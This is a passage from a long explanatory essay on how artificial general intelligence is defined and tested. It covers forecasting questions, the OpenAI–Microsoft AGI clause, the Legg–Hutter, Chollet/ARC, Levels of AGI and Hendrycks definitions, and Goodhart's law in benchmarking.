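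The choice of car is debatable, but forecasters at least know what they are predicting, and they know that a change in the prediction is not due to a change in the definition. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts for Metaculus's AGI questions, including those that require robotics, have moved from about fifty years away to about five.

Barnett later decided that his criteria were out of date and wrote another question, which he thought gave a clearer definition. It relies entirely on a two-hour Turing test whose judges and human participants all know how AI systems tend to fail. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. With ten judges and five human participants, it would pass if five judges ranked it above just one human and the other five ranked it last. The test is harder than this threshold suggests, because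 the judges and human participants are all experts trying to make the machine fail. Metaculus settles the question when someone publishes a credible report of a pass. Its administrators must still judge whether the test was well designed, but that is a much narrower question than whether a machine has general intelligence.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) combines an exact definition of AGI with a panel vote on whether it has been met. Under this definition, AGI is a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in it. The system is compared with how well people did these jobs in 2025, and running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. In April and May 2026, the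 institute asked whether more than half of its panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert thought this 80 per cent likely and, if it happens, expected it by 2050.

This vote resembles the Gallup poll Turing had in mind. It is better because the voters are experts and have a definition to apply, but a forecaster has to predict their opinions as well as the technology. The institute had already had trouble with a question of this kind. In 2025 it asked panelists what percentage of the panel would eventually choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030, and then reported the answers as the probability of each. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that these are different quantities. A panelist who is sure that 23 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid"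 is also sure that most of the panel will choose something else, so her answer does not mean that she gives rapid progress a 23 per cent chance.

The 2026 survey also included a question that could be settled without a vote or the word "AGI". METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete with 80 per cent success, based on how many hours they take a human expert. The median expert predicted that the record would rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Forecasters could see within weeks that progress was faster than they had expected, but they may wait decades to learn how accurate their AGI forecasts were.

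Marcus made a bet of this type in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They listed ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027. Seven of the tasks are to follow a new film, understand a new novel, learn a new video game within hours, write biographies without inventing facts, write legal briefs without inventing cases, produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and translate mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The other three are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human help. Marcus staked $2,000 and Brundage $20,000, and the money goes to charity.

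Only seven of the tasks do not require prize-winning work, so Brundage cannot win unless AI completes at least one that does. Very few people could meet that standard, and somebody will have to judge what "Pulitzer-calibre" means. But the two men do not have to agree on whether a winning system would be an AGI, and neither can change the list after seeing newer models.

### Who gains from a vague claim

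In *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, Hendrix (2025) interviewed three researchers who had written a paper against treating AGI as the field's guiding goal. One of them, Salvaggio, said that vagueness has "a lot of utility" because a company that never defines AGI can call almost any result a step towards it. Another, Margaret Mitchell (not the Melanie Mitchell of earlier sections), chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, described an "illusion of consensus", in which a speaker assumes that everyone knows what AGI means and agrees that it is good. She had worked on assistive technology, where the goal is to help people, and thought that talk of AGI pushes such goals aside.

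The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues more directly that companies keep saying AGI is close because the promise attracts investment. Because companies describe AGI as a wholly new kind of system, the institute says, the faults of present models do not count against it. It adds that a claim is hard to contest when both its meaning and its date are unclear. People who favour a broad definition make nearly the same complaint, but they would solve the problem by calling present systems AGI, faults included.

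The companies clearly gain from the promise of AGI, but it is harder to show that they gain from the vagueness of the term, since an exact promise to automate most office work would presumably attract investors too. Goertzel and Pennachin were already vague in 2007, when hardly anyone was investing in AGI, so the vagueness did not begin with the money. Blili-Hamelin, the third researcher in the interview, had found many accounts of AGI thoughtful and did not accuse everyone who uses the term of bad faith. He objected that the vague word lets people avoid arguing openly about their priorities.

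A vague term helps whoever gets to apply it, and that need not be at the public's expense. It can be at another company's.

### OpenAI's charter and the Microsoft clause

OpenAI's April 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To measure this, an economist would first have to decide what "most" is a share of. In an economy with 40 office workers who earn $100 a day and 60 manual workers who earn $50, a system that outperforms all the office workers but none of the manual workers can do 40 per cent of the jobs but 57 per cent of the work by pay ($4,000 out of $7,000). Whether it is an AGI therefore depends on whether the economist counts jobs or wages.

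She would also need to know which year's work to use. Once machines do a job cheaply, employers stop paying people much for it, and people move to work that machines do badly. A system could therefore outperform humans at most of the valuable work of 2018 but never at most of the valuable work of its own day. She would need to know, too, which humans it has to beat: average workers, the best ones, or workers who use AI themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition specifies each of these points, so OpenAI's could have too. But OpenAI also used a looser definition on its website, where *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

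None of this does much harm in a mission statement. But in July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to delay that judgment, so the two companies needed a more definite definition than the charter's.

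The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a definition of AGI the year before. Under that definition, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. According to documents that OpenAI gave investors, these profits came to about $100 billion.

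This makes sense as a commercial term, because the investors keep their rights until the technology can repay them in full, but it is a poor definition of general intelligence. A narrow program that designed one extremely profitable drug might qualify, while a system more intelligent than any person might not if competitors sold something just as good for almost nothing. The threshold is also not fully exact, because a system needed only the ability to earn the money, and somebody might have had to decide whether it had that ability before the money came in.

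On 28 October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration. According to Microsoft (2025), the companies would stop sharing revenue once the panel did so. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Its exclusive right to offer direct access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, would also last until AGI, but it would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner.

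The panel made it harder for OpenAI to decide in its own favour, but it did not make the definition clearer, at least in public, because Microsoft's announcement gave the experts no criteria to use. Deni Ellis Béchard asked how the experts would decide in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said only that the contractual definition and the process remained the same.

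The companies changed the agreement again on 27 April 2026, before anyone found out. According to OpenAI (2026), its payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies. At about the same time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new company principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interprets as giving AGI less weight than the charter did. By September, when Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, the payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether it had.

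The case strongly supports the view that agreements need a rule for settling them. Two companies with a lot of money at stake could not leave the charter's definition as it was, so they tried a profit threshold and then a panel. In the end they replaced the word "AGI" with dates, as Popper might have recommended, instead of finding a better test for it.

### What a stated test can miss

A common objection to requiring tests is that people can stipulate one that settles their contract but has little to do with the concept of general intelligence, as the profit threshold illustrates. A defender of operational criteria can answer that the parties did not need that concept for their contract, because Microsoft wanted its money back and a dollar figure served that purpose.

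This answer is less convincing because stipulated meanings tend to spread beyond the contracts that define them. The AI Now Institute, for instance, presents the $100 billion figure as an example of what AI companies take AGI to be. The companies could have avoided this by following Bridgman's advice to give each procedure its own name and calling the threshold a profit milestone, which would have lost them only the prestige of the term "AGI".

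Another reply is that a test can fix people's attention on the wrong thing, especially if they choose it early. MIRI's list includes historical examples of this. In 1958 the AI pioneer Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". As late as 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us very close to a machine of superhuman intelligence. Deep Blue later beat the world chess champion without bringing us close to either. Muehlhauser suspected that, had he been writing in the 1960s, he might have made the same mistake about self-driving cars in traffic, because he might not have thought of mapping almost every road in advance, which is partly how Google built one.

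These examples also count in favour of tests. People could see that chess was a bad criterion because somebody had stated it clearly enough for a machine to meet it. If Newell and his colleagues had predicted only that a machine would one day show real insight, their successors might still be arguing about whether Deep Blue had any. Even then, the group recognised that a machine might play excellent chess by a trick as unlike human thought as the wheel is unlike the leg, and so teach us little about the mind.

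How much harm a bad test does depends on how people use it. It does much more harm to a laboratory that spends twenty years on chess because chess is the official criterion than to a forecaster who asks one question about chess. Blili-Hamelin drew a related distinction in Hendrix's interview between exploratory research, in which people are still working out their assumptions, and confirmatory research, in which they test a definite idea. A rough notion of general intelligence is good enough for exploratory research, and a premature test may hinder it. But an executive who announces that AGI has arrived is no longer exploring, so it is reasonable to ask what result would have made him say that it had not.

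## How four precise definitions of general intelligence work

An executive who wanted to name such a result could borrow one of the several precise definitions of general intelligence that researchers have proposed. Four of the best known each specify something different. Shane Legg, who suggested the name "AGI", helped write two of them. One is a mathematical formula that nobody can evaluate, and the other is an easy-to-read grid.

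### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that returns observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will show when two coins are tossed, and it keeps the coins if it guesses right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one head. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

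They turn the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ ∈ E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is a single environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
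- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Σ means that one adds up the weighted rewards from every environment in E.

Since E is infinite, Legg and Hutter could not give every environment the same weight. They gave simpler environments more weight because an intelligent agent should try simple explanations first. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

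Suppose there were only three environments: chess and two games from Legg and Hutter in which the agent has two buttons. In the alternating game, the agent earns 2<sup>−k</sup> in round k if it presses a different button from the one it pressed in the previous round. In the slide game, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide and earn 2<sup>−k−4</sup>, or climb and earn nothing. If it climbs, it slides down in the next round, whatever it presses, and earns 2<sup>−k</sup>.

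One agent plays perfect chess but presses only the "rest" button in the other games. A second agent cannot play chess and alternates between the two buttons, starting with "climb". The complexities in this table are invented, but the rewards in the two button games follow from the rules.

| Environment | K | Weight | Chess program's reward | Alternating agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating game | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 1/2 |
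| Slide game | 6 | 1/64 | 1/16 | 1/3 |
| Chess | 12 | 1/4,096 | 1 | 0 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.0012** | **0.0365** |

The alternating agent scores about 30 times as high as the chess program, though it does nothing but alternate. The chess program gets four times as much of its score from sitting at the bottom of the slide as from perfect chess. With all the environments included, the alternating agent would lose its advantage over agents that learn, because E also contains equally simple games that reward pressing the same button every time. To do well across the whole set, an agent has to find out which game it is in. Legg and Hutter argue that even a crude learner, which just keeps a table of what has earned rewards before, would score higher than Deep Blue, which agrees with the usual judgment that Deep Blue is narrow.

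The formula ranks agents but sets no threshold for general intelligence. Its upper limit is the score of AIXI, an ideal agent Hutter had described earlier, which weighs every environment consistent with what it has seen so far. Anyone who wants to use the formula to decide whether a machine is an AGI must choose a lower threshold, such as an average person's score, though nobody knows what that score is.

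The definition also leaves open the choice of programming language, which affects how long a program is. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language, or "reference machine", adds at most a constant to K, and that the constant is small for any reasonable machine. But even a small constant can matter a great deal, because every extra bit halves the weight. If the reference machine had the rules of chess built in and K for chess fell from 12 to 3, the chess program would score about 0.126 and easily beat the alternating agent. Legg and Hutter's earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, uses one fixed machine. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, repeats Legg and Hutter's suggestion to choose the universal machine with the fewest internal states, which is sensible but still a matter of convention.

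A more serious difficulty is that nobody can compute K. Finding the shortest program that produces something would mean running all the shorter programs to check their output, but some of them never stop, and no general method can tell which. Finding a 500-bit program proves that K is at most 500, but there is no general way to prove that no shorter program exists. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) proposes replacing the weights based on K with others that favour environments a computer can simulate quickly. This helps, but the new weights define a different quantity, and Bridgman would have wanted to give it a different name.

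Legg and Hutter's definition is therefore about as exact as a definition of intelligence can be, once someone fixes the reference machine. But it is not operational, so someone who doubts that a new model is an AGI cannot use it to check. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls it "only a theoretical definition", unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

### Chollet's efficiency of learning, and the ARC puzzles

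In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring all intelligence on one absolute scale. He compares the mind to the body. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but no human body could cope with the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very crude rule at finding the longest one. Chollet concludes that a test of general intelligence has to start from a chosen range of tasks, and that the human range is the only sensible choice.

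Like Wang, he thought that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can build knowledge of a task into a program or train it on unlimited data. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, which depends on four things:

- **Scope** is the range of tasks, with a value for each.
- **Priors** are what the system already knows about a task before it starts. Chollet measures them as the share of the shortest good solution that the system contains from the beginning.
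- **Experience** is the relevant new information that the system receives while it practises.
- **Generalization difficulty** is how far the test differs from the practice. Chollet measures it by how much of the solution is still missing, given what the system started with and the simplest program that would have been perfect in practice.

He illustrates the last of these with points on a line. Suppose −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. If the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true", that rule fails. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one would be right.

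Leaving aside some averaging over the different ways practice might go, each task contributes

value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks in the scope. Imagine two systems that reach the same skill at the same task. One has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.3, and faces a generalization difficulty of 0.6, so the last part of the formula comes to 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. Programmers have built most of the solution into the other, so it has priors of 0.8, experience of 0.1 and a difficulty of only 0.1, which gives 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.11. By Chollet's measure, the first is more than thirteen times as intelligent at this task, though an examiner who looked only at results could not tell them apart.

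Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system because, like Legg and Hutter's, they depend on the length of the shortest program. Chollet wrote only of a "computable approximation". He also said that the value of each task and the level of skill that counts as enough are subjective, and he did not claim that his was the one true definition of intelligence. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, likes the definition but doubts that the sprawling everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it.

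Chollet treated general intelligence as a matter of degree, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, sets a threshold. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A machine that learned even one of those skills much more slowly than people do would not qualify.

The foundation's puzzles are a practical substitute for the formula. In the original Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus of 2019, now called ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that changes one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The design controls each of Chollet's quantities:

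- To control priors, the puzzles rely only on what psychologists think people know more or less from birth, such as that objects persist, that some of them pursue goals, and how to count small numbers.
- To control experience, each puzzle gives only a handful of examples.
- To make generalization necessary, every puzzle has a different rule.

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept the format but required longer chains of reasoning. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Both benchmarks scored only whether the answer was right, not the efficiency that Chollet wanted to measure. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

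ARC also became less able to control for experience. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers, perhaps without meaning to, trained models on so many similar puzzles that the models hardly had to adapt. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's number code for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC.

ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to explore, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win, using a few keys and clicks. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games differ, the designers ask whether one program could solve both and be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs joined together. If so, the games are probably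 too similar. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games and 110 that the organizers keep back for official tests and competitions.

The score depends on how many moves a system makes. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and a system takes *a* moves, the system gets (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup> of the credit, up to a maximum. A system that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25 per cent (*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 2026), and one that takes three times as many gets 11 per cent. To beat the benchmark, a system must match human efficiency on average across all the private games, which it has never seen. In March 2026 the leading systems scored below 1 per cent.

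Counting moves is a fair way to measure experience, but not the only one. A system can compute for any length of time between moves without lowering its score, so one that used a power station's output to choose each move could still get full marks. Bach, who thought that an intelligent system should not need vast computing power, would presumably want to count computation too. Chollet's paper lists computation, energy, time and risk as other things to measure, and the foundation calls its decision to count moves "opinionated".

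ARC-AGI-3 can refute a claim of AGI more easily than it can confirm one. A system that needs ten times as many moves as people do is learning something less efficiently than they can, so it is not an AGI by the foundation's definition. Matching people would show equal efficiency only in short games on coloured grids. The foundation expects to need further versions because it uses the series to measure whatever gap remains between machines and people. Pennachin and Goertzel thought the Turing test could confirm general intelligence more easily than it could rule it out.

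### Levels of AGI

Legg's later definition has no formula and is much easier to meet. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, including Legg, 2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions and replaced the single threshold with a grid. The rows give levels of performance, and the columns separate narrow systems from general ones. The examples show where the paper placed systems as of September 2023.

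| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a simple rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
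| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

An evaluator rates a general system by the level it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks. These tasks are non-physical and include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. The language models of 2023 were "Competent" at writing short essays and simple code but only "Emerging" at mathematics and factual accuracy, so overall they were "Emerging AGI".

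"Emerging AGI" is a broad category, since a system can enter it by doing about as well as an unskilled person. Its definition is also fairly exact, because it specifies which people to compare the system with and how to combine results from different tasks. A claim that a system qualifies can therefore be shown to be false, as with the coffee test. Deep Blue does not qualify, and neither does a chatbot that does worse than an unskilled person at most things.

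With the grid, two people who disagree about whether AGI exists can also find that they accept the same facts. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's idea of AGI at "Emerging" and the one in OpenAI's charter at "Exceptional", three levels higher. They think "Competent AGI" best matches what most people had meant by the term. The levels help only if people mention them, and a newspaper headline may well report a "Level 1 AGI" as AGI.

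Placing a system at a level still takes judgment. Morris and colleagues describe their placings as approximate until someone produces a standard set of tasks, and in 2023 they only discussed what such a set would need. They wanted tasks that people value, even if these are harder to score automatically. If an evaluator lists 100 tasks and a system reaches the 50th percentile on 55 of them, it is a "Competent AGI". If another evaluator replaces ten of those 55 with tasks that the system does badly, it reaches the level on only 45 and drops to "Emerging". Because the definition requires only "most" tasks, the system that passed 55 could also be hopeless at the other 45 and still qualify, provided that it could learn new skills.

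The levels measure skill more finely than breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who discuss the grid in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), objected that the grid treats generality as all or nothing. They proposed five levels of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. This is a good objection to the grid's two columns, because Morris and colleagues themselves define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level, and a range can be wider or narrower.

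### Ten abilities from the theory of human intelligence

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) called the term AGI "not very useful" and said there was no clear point at which AGI would be reached. It favored watching for particular dangerous abilities, such as expert virology. Seven months later, Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt were among 33 people, including Gary Marcus, who proposed such a point in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

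To make this measurable, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from patterns in a century of mental test results. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities in one version of the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, built ten abilities from the rest, and gave each 10 per cent of the total score. They scored two models on this scale, where 100 per cent means a system is an AGI.

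| Ability (10 per cent each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

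Both models scored zero for storing new memories. The tests for this ability include recalling an address from earlier in the day and summarizing the end of a draft the user shared the day before. Retrieval, the recall of what a system already knows, is a separate ability, and both models lost marks there for making things up.

A system that is perfect at nine of the abilities but cannot store memories scores 9 × 10 + 0 = 90 per cent, the same as a system that scores 90 per cent on every ability. The two would be very different to work with, because the first would have to start from nothing every morning. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example and describe the fault as a form of "amnesia". They recommend publishing the capability profile, which lists the score for each ability, as well as the total.

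*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes combining the scores so that a severe gap counts for more. Its method varies an exponent, p. The standard average of this kind is calculated by raising each score (as a fraction) to the power p, averaging the results and taking the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. With p = 0.5 the forgetful system gets 0.9<sup>2</sup> = 81 per cent, while the even one still gets 90, and GPT-5 falls from 57 to about 49. As p approaches zero, the overall score of any system with a zero in one ability falls to zero. The systems are the same whatever the value of p, so choosing p means deciding how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

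Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, only a score of 100 per cent counts as AGI. Rhythm and musical judgment are worth one per cent each, so a system that failed only those would fall two points short. A blind professor could score at most 90, because she would fail the visual tests. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that 100 per cent describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, not just someone with a degree. Their definition, like other demanding ones, therefore excludes many people.

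A machine might also fail the battery and still be generally intelligent, because its mind might not be organized like a person's. For example, it could consist of several programs, each stupid by itself, that together think as well as any adult and keep their memories in an outside database. Hendrycks and colleagues treat searching a database as a "contortion" that uses one strength to hide a weakness, and they do not count it as real memory. Yet a model that writes out its reasoning step by step also uses one ability, writing, to support another, and they tested GPT-5 in a mode that lets it do this. It is not obvious why written reasoning should count as part of the system if a database does not.

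Their discussion suggests a reply. They say that contortions break down in practice, because feeding a model an ever longer record of past work is slow and expensive, and fails on jobs that take days or weeks. They add that looking up facts in a database is no substitute for learning from experience. If so, a machine's reliance on such aids will show in its performance, and testers need not care how it is built. But if an outside memory worked as well as a human one for months, this reply would give testers no reason to mark the machine down. The objection therefore succeeds against using the battery to deny that a very unfamiliar machine is an AGI. It is much weaker against the claim that GPT-5 lacked something important, which users could see when they had to explain the same project to it again.

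The percentages look more exact than the grading behind them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe each task and give examples instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so that testers can use the best tests available at the time and developers cannot train for one particular set. The drawback is that people have to grade the results by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that different graders may reach different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that psychologists developed the underlying theory long before anyone applied it to AI, but that someone still had to choose how to adapt the tests and weight the results.

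Another index based on the same theory shows how much that choice can vary. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses five abilities and gives half of the total to sensorimotor ability, because human thinking depends heavily on having a body. However well it reasoned, a language model with no body could score at most 50 per cent on this index, but it could score 100 per cent on the one by Hendrycks and colleagues.

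### Majumdar's argument that AGI is relative

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that every definition of AGI depends on a choice of this kind. He considers the statement "this agent is an AGI" incomplete unless it specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score performance, and how much computing power, time and data the agent may use. The frequencies form what he calls a task distribution. An agent counts as an AGI relative to these choices if it satisfies nine conditions, including breadth, the ability to adapt, and robustness. To be broad, it must reach a set score on all but a small share of the tasks drawn from the distribution.

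He derives a series of theorems from this. Some are sound but modest:

- **The verdict can change with the distribution.** If an agent does well at one task and badly at another, it can pass when only the first ever comes up and fail when only the second does.
- **A guarantee for every distribution is only as good as the worst task.** If an agent scores 95 per cent on a thousand tasks and 3 per cent on one more, somebody could choose a distribution consisting of that task alone, and the agent's average would be 3 per cent.
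- **A large enough shift destroys breadth.** If there is any task that the agent fails, adding enough of that task to the mix will push its failures above the limit.

The proof of the first theorem uses distributions that contain only one task, which is odd in a paper about generality, because a chess program would meet the breadth condition if chess were the only task. The theorem shows that some change of distribution can alter whether a system counts as generally intelligent, but not that a reasonable change would.

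Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" shifts can destroy AGI, but his proof does not support this. How large a shift is needed depends on the margin by which the agent passed. Suppose that an agent may fail 10 per cent of tasks. If it fails 9 per cent, replacing a little over 1 per cent of the task mix with a task it cannot do will put it over the limit. If it fails only 2 per cent, it will still pass after any change that affects no more than 8 per cent of the mix.

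Some of Majumdar's other arguments have gaps too. In the theorem on robustness, he treats any chance of a serious drop in performance as breaking a guarantee that explicitly allows some chance of one. He also argues from Rice's theorem, a result about what programs can compute about other programs, that no program could reliably certify that another is an AGI. But that theorem concerns programs that may run forever, while Majumdar's agents work within limits. With a finite list of tasks and a time limit for each, a tester could run the agent on all of them.

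Each of the four definitions includes a choice about which tasks count or how to weight them. For each definition, one can name a change to that choice that would alter some judgments of general intelligence.

| Definition | What it measures an agent on | A change that could alter a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Every environment a computer could simulate, with more weight on simple ones | A reference machine with chess built in |
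| Chollet, as ARC-AGI-3 applies him | Unfamiliar games that need no learned knowledge | Charging for computation as well as for moves |
| Morris and colleagues | Most non-physical tasks that people value | Replacing ten tasks in a list of a hundred |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten human abilities with equal weight | Giving half of the total to physical skill |

Majumdar concludes that claims about when AGI will arrive are undefined unless the speaker specifies the tasks and how to score them. This is a fair criticism of many public predictions, but forecasters can answer it by specifying both, as the Forecasting Research Institute largely did.

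GPT-5's total of 57 per cent depends on how the ten abilities are weighted. If each could count for anything from 5 to 15 per cent, the total could be as low as 43.5 per cent or as high as 70.5, so the exact figure is not very important. But GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten abilities, so no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. Nor could either model reach 100 per cent if long-term memory storage counted at all towards the total.

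## When a test is passed and the dispute goes on

Someone who adopts an operational definition of general intelligence agrees in advance to accept the result of a test. When a machine passes, though, people often conclude that the test was flawed. They did so after Deep Blue won at chess, after a language model won Turing's game in 2025, and after GPT-6 Astra got an almost perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. Whether this was reasonable depends on what a good score is evidence of.

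### A student's program that passed IQ tests

In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe described a program that took ordinary IQ tests and, on some of them, scored above the human average of 100. It was a third-year student's project that took a quarter of a semester. It had only about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. The program recognized a few common kinds of question, such as finding the next number in 3, 5, 9, 17, 33 (the gaps double, so the answer is 65) or adding letters that complete two words at once. For the other kinds, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the score that random guessing would earn. The program could only answer these questions.

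The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) how to find out whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. They were writing about qualities, such as anxiety or intelligence, that no single measurement defines. A tester has to work out what else should be true of people who have more of the quality, and check whether it is true of those with higher scores. If a test measures intelligence, for example, people who do well on it should also do well on other intelligence tests and learn a new job faster. If they don't, the test may be bad, the tester's theory of intelligence may be wrong, or the study may have been badly run.

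The evidence that IQ tests are valid comes from people, whose abilities tend to be correlated. If skill at number series and skill at reading have a correlation of 0.6, someone who is two standard deviations above average at number series will, on average, be 1.2 above average at reading, so an examiner who tests one learns something about the other. Psychologists disagree about why this happens, but people have brains built on the same plan and learn in broadly similar ways. Sanghi and Dowe's program had no such brain, and an examiner could learn nothing from its skill at number series about whether it could read a newspaper. The tests weren't valid for the program, though they remained as valid for people as before.

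Abilities can correlate in machines too. Ilić and Gignac found in 2024 that language models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. But testers have to establish this correlation separately for machines, and a developer can weaken it at any time by training a model for one test.

For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, or standard tests, for language models. They found weaknesses in how designers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers. Only 16 per cent of the studies used statistical tests to compare models.

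The student's program also illustrates Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a discussion of British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. The law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure", and this can happen without anyone cheating. Solving number series was a fair sign of a person's reasoning ability, but it stopped being one when a programmer set out to write a program that could do it.

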